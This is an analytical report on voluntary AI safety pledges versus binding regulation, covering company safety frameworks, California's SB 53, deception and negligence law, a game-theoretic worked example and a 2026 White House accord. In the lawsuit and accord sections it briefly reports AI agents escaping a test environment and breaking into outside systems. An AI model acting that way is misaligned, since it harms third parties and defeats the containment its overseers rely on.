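# Voluntary AI safety pledges and binding AI regulation: where each works and where each fails

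## What counts as a pledge and what counts as a binding rule

AI safety pledges and AI safety laws are the two main ways governments and the public have tried to limit the dangers of the most capable AI models. Starting in 2023, companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and report what they found. The European Union and several US states have since turned parts of those promises into law. Defenders of pledges point to their speed and flexibility, while defenders of regulation reply that a company faces no penalty for breaking a promise. Others are more pessimistic about both, arguing that pledges, laws and government testing bodies all hold up best when little is at stake and worst when a government wants to loosen them.

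In this report, a voluntary pledge is a company's public promise about its conduct that no law requires it to make or keep. A binding rule is a duty that the company cannot choose to drop and that a public authority or court can punish it for breaching. To prevent harm, either can limit how a company builds, releases or uses a model, and the report calls any such limit a safeguard. The report mostly discusses frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

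### Four questions

Many real arrangements fit neither definition neatly. They are better classified by whether the company can drop the safeguard on its own, who checks compliance, who decides whether there has been a breach, and what happens after one.

A safety framework is a company's own published account of which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a framework. All twelve frameworks allow for revision. Nine set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

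The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026 describes itself as voluntary. The chief executive and a designated officer propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has an oversight role in the company. Staff can report suspected breaches, anonymously if they wish. The company then investigates, and it must notify the board if it confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, but it can decide whether to notify the public. About once a year, an outside reviewer examines whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

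In one small example, the same company wrote a rule, found that it had broken it, judged how much the breach mattered and changed the rule. Reviewing the first year of its policy in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) found that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months, saying that rushed tests are worse tests, which may well be a good reason.

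A pledge made to a government differs little from one a company makes on its own, except that the government is an audience for it. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, studied the promises companies made to the Biden administration from 2023 and found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor them or to inform the public about progress. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) likewise finds no forum in which a company must justify its safety decisions. Oddly, the promises proved more durable than Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump rescinded the order, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody undid the voluntary commitments.

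Under a testing agreement, an outsider examines the model. This is usually a safety institute, a government body that tests AI models and advises on their risks. Most of these institutes cannot stop a release. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by a Washington think tank, lists CAISI agreements with five developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. It is harder to establish what happens after a bad result. In June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting companies to submit their strongest models for federal review up to 30 days before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Three months later, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the White House to publish the framework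 for that review.

A party to a contract can sue if the other party breaks it, but this helps only if the contract promises something worth suing over. *Can we rely on information sharing* (2023), a study by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, examined major AI developers' terms of use and found no assurances about quality, reliability or accuracy.

A disclosure statute requires a company to publish or report information, while a conduct statute requires or forbids certain actions with the model, as the EU's AI Act does in part. California's SB 53 is mostly about disclosure, but it is unusual in also holding a company to its own safety framework. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The company chooses most of the content and may change it, provided that it publishes the new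 text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a company that fails to follow its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Finally, a government can act on a named company or model under powers it already holds. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut non-US citizens off from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

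| Form of safeguard | Can the company drop it alone? | Who checks? | Who decides there was a breach? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own safety framework | Yes, by its own procedure | Its staff, and reviewers it invites | The company | Internal correction, bad press, perhaps a deception claim |
| Pledge to a government | Yes | Often nobody; sometimes outside researchers | Nobody with authority | Bad press, perhaps a deception claim |
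| Testing agreement with a safety institute | Yes, on paper | The institute | No public answer | No known fine; possibly an unfriendly government |
| Contract term | No, while the contract runs | The other party | A court or arbitrator | Damages, or the end of the contract |
| Disclosure statute (SB 53) | The duty, no; the content of its framework, largely yes | State officials and anyone who reads the documents | A court, if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million per violation |
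| Conduct statute (EU AI Act) | No | A regulator | The regulator, then the courts on appeal | Fines, or limits on selling the model |
| Direct government order | No | The agency that issued it | The agency, then a court if the company challenges it | Legal penalties |

Further down the table, the company loses the freedom to walk away, but someone else can still excuse it. A customer can waive a contract term, an attorney general can decline to sue, and an agency can withdraw its order. Every row may also have an enforcement gap, which is the difference between what a pledge or law requires and what anyone checks and punishes.

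### Between voluntary and binding

Lawyers already grade instruments by how binding they are. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses five tiers, running from statutes, through rules that agencies make under statutes, to soft law, strategies and non-binding texts. It leaves out voluntary codes unless following the code creates a formal presumption that a company has met a legal duty already in force. Signing such a code is voluntary only in a limited sense, because a company that declines still has to obey the law behind it.

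Most international AI agreements are not binding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds only one binding instrument among those it surveys, a Council of Europe treaty, and even that lets its parties choose how to deal with the private sector. A treaty can therefore bind the states that ratify it while changing little for companies.

The five-tier scheme sorts by formal legal status, not practical effect, which is sensible for a catalogue but can mislead. SB 53 is a statute, yet the regulated company drafts much of what it must obey. The federal testing framework of June 2026 may be the opposite, voluntary on paper but binding in practice. CSIS, whose analysis stops in that month, describes it as only voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that it has since become voluntary "in name only", and that the president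 in effect licenses the most powerful models by deciding what standards they must meet and when companies may release them. Outsiders can hardly tell whether the framework is voluntary in practice, because it is unpublished. If a company refused to take part and released its model without reprisal, that would show that it is.

Officials have also used the term "morally binding." Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported on the accord that six companies signed in September 2026. The term is not a legal category, and unless some further law applies to such a promise, the answers to the four questions are the same as for any other pledge to a government.

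### How a promise acquires legal force

Deception law often applies to pledges. It is the general consumer and competition law that punishes companies for misleading statements, including statements about safety. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it nationally, and the states have close equivalents. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* gives the federal test: a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.

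Soon after the White House announced the 2023 commitments, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye, argued that the FTC could enforce them. Senior executives had affirmed the promises in public, and some companies had repeated them on their own websites. Many of the promises were vague, but a few, such as the promise of internal and external testing, were specific enough to be proved false. The FTC had already brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring personal data from the EU to the United States. Careful wording protects a company only partly, because the FTC looks at the net impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer.

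The commentary predicted that the FTC would probably find ways to enforce the pledges. The federal cases described in Inside Privacy's *FTC Challenges Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims* are much more modest. In one, Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent accurate" when independent testing showed much lower accuracy. The FTC has always pursued false product claims of this kind, which are quite different from broken promises about catastrophic risk.

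State attorneys general have come closer to making safety assurances enforceable. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. California sued in November, after OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public of robust monitoring and secure test environments, and that it broke its own internal policies. The suit relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance. These are still allegations, but if a court accepts the theory, a company's published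 safety assurances will carry legal risk even where no AI statute requires them.

A company's legal risk from its safety assurances depends on how precise they are. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) illustrates this with an investors' lawsuit against General Motors and its self-driving subsidiary Cruise. Executives had said the cars were "fully driverless" and had "Level 4 autonomy". The judge held that investors could not sue over "fully driverless", which reasonable people would take to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. The judge treated "Level 4" differently because an engineering standard defines it, which gave the court something to measure the statement against. General talk of safety and responsibility often counts as puffery, meaning praise too vague for anyone to rely on.

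The same case shows how a disclosure duty can give a public statement more legal weight. After a Cruise car struck and dragged a pedestrian, the company suggested in public that the car had stopped on impact. Mandatory reports to regulators described the incident more fully, and the court compared the public statement against them. SB 53 will generate more records of this kind, because developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and have only 24 hours when an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone (McGuireWoods, 2025).

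Deception law has two weaknesses as a way of holding companies to their pledges. First, it rewards vagueness. Pao and colleagues give companies sound advice when they recommend using plain, non-technical language in public statements and checking for words such as "all" and "fully", which turn a general message into a testable one. Second, it prohibits only misleading people, and a company that weakens a safeguard and announces the change has usually misled nobody. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's personal commentary on the 2026 revision, observes that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had said so, though readers could easily get the impression that it had bound itself.

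Negligence law is another way for voluntary standards to gain legal force. According to Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, American courts generally treat failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight for this reason. But a negligence suit requires an injured party, so it comes after the harm, which is a serious drawback when the harm is a catastrophe.

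### Stakes and the cost of compliance

The claim that safeguards fail "when the stakes are high" can mean that they fail when a failure could do great harm (the stakes themselves), or when a company would have to give up a lot of money, time or market position to keep them (the cost of compliance). The two are easy to confuse because a model dangerous enough to need strict limits is often valuable too.

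Pledges that guard against similarly grave harms can differ greatly in how much they cost a company to keep. Anthropic's policy provides for classifiers, which automatically filter dangerous requests and answers, on models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. Few harms are graver, yet the classifiers cost little compared with the business they protect. The model stays on sale, while the company pays for some extra computing and turns away some legitimate researchers, though it can turn away fewer by exempting trusted users. A promise to stop developing new models until adequate protections exist guards against harm of the same order, but a company that kept it could lose its place in the market.

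*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic's February 2026 revision dropped the company's commitment to pause but lowered none of its existing mitigations. Anthropic's stated reason was that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A clarification in April added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not commit it to doing so. The stakes alone would not have predicted which safeguard was dropped, and the burden each placed on the company would have been a better predictor. One case proves little, but it is reason enough to record stakes and burden separately whenever a safeguard holds or fails.

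### Three kinds of state pressure

State pressure is a government's use of contracts, orders, threats or new laws to make a company, institute or regulator change a safeguard. Sometimes the government wants the safeguard to be stricter.

A government may want a safeguard loosened. For example, a defence ministry can make a contract conditional on the supplier dropping terms that forbid the ministry's intended use of a model. A government may also want a model restricted, so that fewer people can use it or the company releases it later. The export control directive of June 2026 imposed such a restriction, and the federal testing framework does too, if the Center for American Progress is right about it.

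A government can also weaken whoever writes or enforces the rules instead of acting on the companies. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws his administration considers onerous. CSIS describes the order as part of a wider push for federal pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law. Deception law can serve the same purpose. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on AI companies that secretly steer their systems' answers. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* reports that one of the policy's examples, which names Colorado's AI Act, was altering answers to avoid liability under state laws.

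A single administration can do several of these things. Within seven months, the US government moved against state AI laws and cut off foreign access to two frontier models. If a company keeps a safeguard that its government demands it remove, that shows a pledge can survive pressure, but obeying an order to restrict access shows only that companies obey orders. When a regulator loses power, it is too early to tell how the companies it supervised will behave.

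### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- 21 July 2023: Seven AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies agree at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.
- June 2024: The European Union enacts its AI Act.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes the Biden-era requirement that PPC Land compares with the later voluntary review.
- September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, which takes effect in January 2026.
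- December 2025: Trump signs the order against state AI laws; New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, a law similar to SB 53.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic issues version 3.0 of its policy, without the commitment to pause.
- June 2026: Trump creates the voluntary pre-release review on 2 June; the export control directive follows on 12 June.
- 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House accord, as Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026).
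- 16 November 2026: California sues OpenAI, the date given in ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

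## The case for voluntary pledges

Some defenders of pledges see them as the first stage of regulation. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the independent analyst Wildeford argues that companies should try out safety practices first, and that governments can then write the workable ones into law. Others think a pledge may be enough. After six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei, who signed the accord as Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

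The two groups share most of their arguments, but some help only the first group. For example, using pledges to learn what a good law would contain makes sense only if somebody eventually writes that law.

### Speed

The White House accord took about a week to write, while the European Union's AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to enactment. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the accord to a conversation Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had at a state dinner for China's president, where he sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft, and that Huang gathered support among the other guests before a White House lunch the following Tuesday.

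The drafting went quickly partly because the drafters left out the hard parts. The September text had no dates, and the companies needed another nine weeks to agree on some. Zuckerberg answered that nobody meant the accord to be the last word, and that its merit was being something the whole industry could accept. That is a fair but partial reply. Even with the delay, the companies are due to have auditors in place three months after signing, and few legislatures could act that quickly.

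Wildeford points out another difficulty, which is that there may not be enough time for voluntary AI safety practices to develop into regulation. Airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily and regulators later built on them, but the process took decades. Although a pledge can be written quickly, turning it into established practice and then into law can be slow.

### Who knows the technology

Wildeford also points out that lawmakers would be regulating harms that nobody has studied well, using protective techniques that are still at an early stage. Companies are better placed to work out how to meet a broad safety goal. Scott Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran who helps lead the White House's AI task force, similarly said that the worst mistake would be to "assume a static set of knowledge" and build a regulatory scheme on it (Curi, 2026, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*). The vice president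 has also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

A law that relies on government expertise can be weak if the government has too little of it. In June 2026 OpenAI, which later signed the accord, proposed a federal law that would make companies submit models to CAISI, the American safety institute, before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release under this proposal, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to test a model in time, the company would only have to wait for the deadline to pass before releasing it.

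A company can know about a danger and still do nothing. On the day of the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Expertise did not help there because the experts did not make the decisions. But *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord, so a company's private knowledge does sometimes lead it to hold back.

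Defenders of the accord can reply that it addresses this problem, since an independent board committee would receive reports from the company's safety staff and auditors. Directors would then depend less on the executives responsible for the product to hear bad news. The government's lack of expertise is also partly a budget problem. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier developers to examine, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from nothing. Pledges may also help the government build that expertise. Curi reports that the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews have already covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

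### Trying methods before law fixes them

Nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. A company can correct a flaw in its own framework, as Anthropic did with its testing interval, but a flaw in a statute stays until legislators amend it. Wildeford adds that trying a practice voluntarily gives legislators evidence that it is workable and will not backfire.

A company that can improve a voluntary safeguard can also weaken it. In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. In early 2025 it dropped that commitment, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford allows that Google may have been right to change course, in which case the flexibility was useful. But it can be hard for outsiders to tell a retreat from a sensible correction,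 and the company chooses how to describe the change.

Fear of public anger and government action is supposed to stop companies from backsliding. Wildeford cautions that this works only if people and governments are paying attention. The public was paying attention in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The threat of government action was much weaker, since Trump promised on the day of the accord that he would "never stifle" the technology. Some threat remained, because some of his senior officials favour more oversight.

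A second objection is that trial and error works only when people survive the errors. Wildeford's example is the Austin Dam, which collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people, after which Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law. A sufficiently bad AI failure might leave no chance to pass a similar law. This is a strong reason not to wait for an accident before acting, but a much weaker reason not to experiment with test methods while the models can still do only limited damage.

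A binding law can also allow flexible methods. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a voluntary code, drafted by independent experts, that helps companies meet them. Experts can revise a code without amending the statute. The need for flexibility is therefore a strong argument against writing detailed test procedures into legislation, but a rather weak one against legislating at all.

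### One promise in many countries

Sixteen companies agreed to one text in Seoul in 2024 without waiting for their governments to negotiate a treaty. Under the commitments published by the AI Seoul Summit (2024), companies assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also consider the results of outside evaluations, including those by "their home governments". This wording allows a company in any country to sign without putting itself under a foreign regulator. Wildeford notes that by the Paris summit, G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had produced a safety framework, as had the large American developers.

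But a pledge covers only the companies willing to make it, and those companies may need it least. A statute also covers companies that would not volunteer, and it can apply to foreign companies that sell in its market, as the EU's AI Act does. The White House accord, for example, has six signatories, all of them American. Trump had little interest in extending cooperation to China, telling reporters "we're leading" and asking why he would want to do anything. But the US and China had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

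Voluntary pledges can cover companies that national or state laws do not. A California statute does not cover a model that a foreign company develops and uses entirely in its own country, but that company can still sign a pledge, and outsiders can then criticize it if it breaks its promise. How much this is worth depends on whether companies keep promises that nobody enforces, which has to be judged from their record rather than from the number of signatures.

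### What an early law could lock in

Some supporters of pledges worry more about a bad law that nobody can repeal than about having no law. Wildeford cites as a warning the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law that requires environmental reviews of major projects. Full reviews can take more than four or five years, and they have delayed clean energy projects that an environmental law should encourage. He also thinks that driverless cars are probably already safer than human drivers and that regulators are delaying them by setting standards too high. With AI, legislators might choose a test that soon stops measuring anything important, and companies would still have to pass it.

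Curi reports that Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worry that new regulation could reduce competition among frontier companies. The reasoning is familiar from other industries, where a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over much more revenue than a small one can.

Large companies can also write voluntary standards to suit themselves. Zuckerberg, whose company has one of the world's biggest AI budgets, drafted the accord, and the six signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for the industry. Even if a smaller developer faces no fine for ignoring those standards, its customers could demand them, and a court could treat them as the measure of reasonable care. Legislators can at least exempt small companies openly, as California did by limiting the main duties in SB 53 to large developers.

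Existing laws still apply to some uses of AI when lawmakers hold off on new ones. When a political consultant used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the New Hampshire primary, the Federal Communications Commission relied on a 1991 law about robocalls. Wildeford reports fines of $6 million for the consultant and $1 million for the company that carried the calls. Such penalties come after the harm, though, and he concedes that imposing them is different from containing the damage.

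The evidence that binding AI rules would become entrenched is mostly by analogy. Environmental reviews and driverless cars show that safety rules can outlast their usefulness or do more harm than good, but the frontier AI laws are too new to have done either.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is the most prominent recent test of these arguments. It has a president's signature, the support of most of the leading American developers, and more detail about internal checks than an ordinary statement of principles. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump signed an order the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and the accord's name reflects this change in official vocabulary.

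*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was giving the keynote at its developer conference that day. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but neither company signed. Both companies had already made safety promises of their own, in frameworks published by the time of the Paris summit.

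The text is a single page, with a second page for signatures. It sets out four layers of control, partly in response to incidents that summer in which AI agents broke into outside systems. One task is to monitor a model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its designers intended. On 3 December the companies met the administration's task force and added deadlines. The table combines Mascellino's account of the September text with the deadlines from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

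| Layer | Promise in September 2026 | Date added in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
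| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls, receive the teams' and auditors' reports, and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The last commitment is weaker than the others. The companies agreed to form a team and hire an auditor, but The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that they "will aim to" have the committee meet. The December statement names SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

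The task force that negotiated these dates, called the Super Intelligence Force, comes closest to supervising the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Kupor, Michael and Andrew Ferguson are vice chairs. Curi reported in early October that the group would work for 120 days and then make recommendations to the president. If the 120 days began around then, they would end at about the time of the companies' January deadlines, leaving the group little time to see whether the new controls work.

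The accord sets no penalty for breaking it, and nobody is responsible for enforcing it. The task force can call meetings and announce dates, but the commitments remain voluntary. The accord also sets no deadline for completing an audit. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, hold its board meeting in January and meet every deadline before the auditor had reported anything. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but made no commitment on this.

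Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells AI assurance, argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favourable report, while another paid for a thorough audit, and both would have kept the same promise. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the auditors' work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from another auditor, also calls for rules, partly to protect careful auditors from cheaper and sloppier rivals. Both have a commercial interest in rules that would favour established auditors, but they are right that such rules are missing.

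A supporter of pledges might reply that the profession can fill that gap without legislation, as Desai's own article partly suggests. She describes a new service, from the professional body for American accountants and a partner called AIUC, that combines an established type of security audit with quarterly technical testing of AI agents. Such standards could spread faster than a law. But companies choose whether to use them, and a company with something to hide has a reason to prefer an easier audit.

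The administration also has an answer to the missing penalty. Kupor and other officials believe that outside audits and direct reporting to boards have serious consequences under securities law, comparable to traditional government oversight, according to Curi. This is reasonable, because once an auditor has warned the directors in writing that a control is failing, the company takes a much greater risk if it tells investors that the control works. The pressure is greatest on public companies, which have to make regular disclosures. At the time of the accord, Anthropic was still preparing to go public and OpenAI had said it would delay doing so. Private companies can also face claims if they mislead investors, however.

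But securities law protects investors, and a company can endanger the public without deceiving its shareholders. The officials' argument also depends on the auditor finding the problem and writing it down. If a lenient auditor examines only the controls that work, the directors receive a clean report, the company can truthfully tell investors about it, and there may be no false statement to sue over.

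## The case for binding regulation

Supporters of regulation do not want AI companies to choose their own auditors. About two weeks before the White House accord, twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, they asked Congress to require independent audits and to have the government set enforceable safety standards for advanced AI. They also asked Congress to leave states free to go further.

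Some of the companies that binding rules would cover say they want them too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares proposals that the heads of three leading developers published that summer. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from the start to block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded body under federal oversight, like FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Its reviews would start as voluntary and could become compulsory. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposes an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. All three want outsiders to test frontier models before public release.

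### Competition

In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the act, uses a story to explain the pressure on a careful company. One company spends six months on safety testing, while its rival spends three and launches first. The careful company loses customers, so next time it also tests for three months, then two, then one.

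AI companies often say that competition discourages caution. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it warned that without the law, labs could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories wrote that every company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They are well placed to know about this pressure, but it is also convenient for a company to blame its rivals for its own weak safeguards.

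The argument predates the current race. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made it in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. They were careful about its main assumption, that a company gains a good deal by being first. Latecomers can learn from the leader's research and wait until the market and the regulations are clearer, and in many industries they do better than the pioneer. If that is true of AI, companies have less reason to cut corners. But even without a finishing line, there will be a race if several companies of similar strength each want to stay slightly ahead.

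### A worked example

In this invented example, two labs each decide whether to keep a costly safeguard or skip it. The numbers are in arbitrary units of profit and loss.

| | Lab B keeps | Lab B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A keeps** | A: −2, B: −2 | A: −7, B: +1 |
| **Lab A skips** | A: +1, B: −7 | A: −4, B: −4 |

If Lab B keeps the safeguard, Lab A's payoff is −2 if it keeps it too and +1 if it skips it. If Lab B skips, Lab A gets −7 by keeping and −4 by skipping. Skipping is better by 3 in both cases, so Lab A should skip regardless of what it expects Lab B to do. Lab B reasons the same way, and both end up at −4 when they could have had −2, because skipping gains a lab 3 but lowers its rival's payoff by 5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the real labs.

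Suppose the law fines a lab F for skipping the safeguard, and the authorities catch a lab that skips with probability p. The average fine for skipping is then pF. If the rival keeps the safeguard, a lab gets 1 − pF by skipping and −2 by keeping it. If the rival skips, the lab gets −4 − pF by skipping and −7 by keeping it. In both cases, keeping the safeguard is better once pF is greater than 3. If the authorities catch one offender in ten, F must exceed 30, which is ten times what a lab gains by skipping. If they catch half, a fine of just over 6 is enough. Both labs then keep the safeguard and get −2, and neither pays a fine.

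The fine needed to deter a lab from skipping a safeguard depends on how much the lab gains by skipping it and how likely it is to be caught, not on how much harm the safeguard prevents. A penalty can therefore look severe but deter very little. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the expected fine for one violation is at most $100,000, which is trivial for a company that spends billions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic has proposed penalties that would depend on global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations.

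Fines have a limited effect because a company cannot pay more than it has. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, observes that labs will discount their liability for a catastrophe that would bankrupt them anyway. This supports letting a regulator stop a release. A lab that cannot sell the model until the safeguard is in place never receives the extra 3 from skipping it, although someone still has to notice that the safeguard is missing.

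### What can sustain a pledge without a fine

The example leaves out lawsuits, resignations and lost customers, which make skipping the safeguard less attractive. If a lab would lose more than 3 from these by skipping, it will keep the safeguard even without a fine.

The labs also face this choice more than once. Suppose each keeps the safeguard until the other skips it, and then skips it in every later round. A lab that cheats gains 3 now and loses 2 in each later round, because both labs then get −4 instead of −2. With these numbers, a lab gains nothing by cheating if it values a payoff in the next round at least 60% as much as the same payoff now. But the threat works only if each lab can see what the other has done.

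*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, with no government, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. In a middle range, racing and holding back are both stable, so the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects of the other. When the risk is high enough, firms no longer gain from racing. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they release a model, because a firm that breaks its restraint can build a longer lead before its rival responds. A law that only requires disclosure could therefore help firms keep promises that the law does not enforce.

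A lab may also bear some of the danger itself. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game in which an unsafe choice moves a company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and is always better within a single round. But each unsafe choice raises the company's risk of a later setback, and the average race lasts nine rounds, so a company that makes the unsafe choice every round may still lose.

Customers can also reward safety when they notice an AI system's harms and bear the costs. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells access to its AI to other businesses. Those businesses bear costs when the AI is unsafe and will pay more for a safer one, and competition among them generally raises the developer's investment in safety. However, Askell and colleagues point out that most customers cannot judge the safety of a complex AI system for themselves.

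Insurers have an interest in preventing accidents but are reluctant to cover the largest ones. Thomas reports that the pool of private American nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft, and that the government insures a further layer above that. After decades of failure, cyber insurers did improve their clients' security, mainly by insisting on established precautions such as prompt software updates. This suggests insurance is better at stopping the worst practices than at finding the best ones.

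Staff have influence because they are hard to replace. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a rough count in which signatories of the July statement make up nearly 10% of Anthropic's workforce and about 3% of OpenAI's. Yet these employees took their request to the government, presumably because they doubted that pressure on their own employers would be enough. Staff protest led Google to make its weapons pledge but did not stop the company from later dropping it.

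### Harm to outsiders

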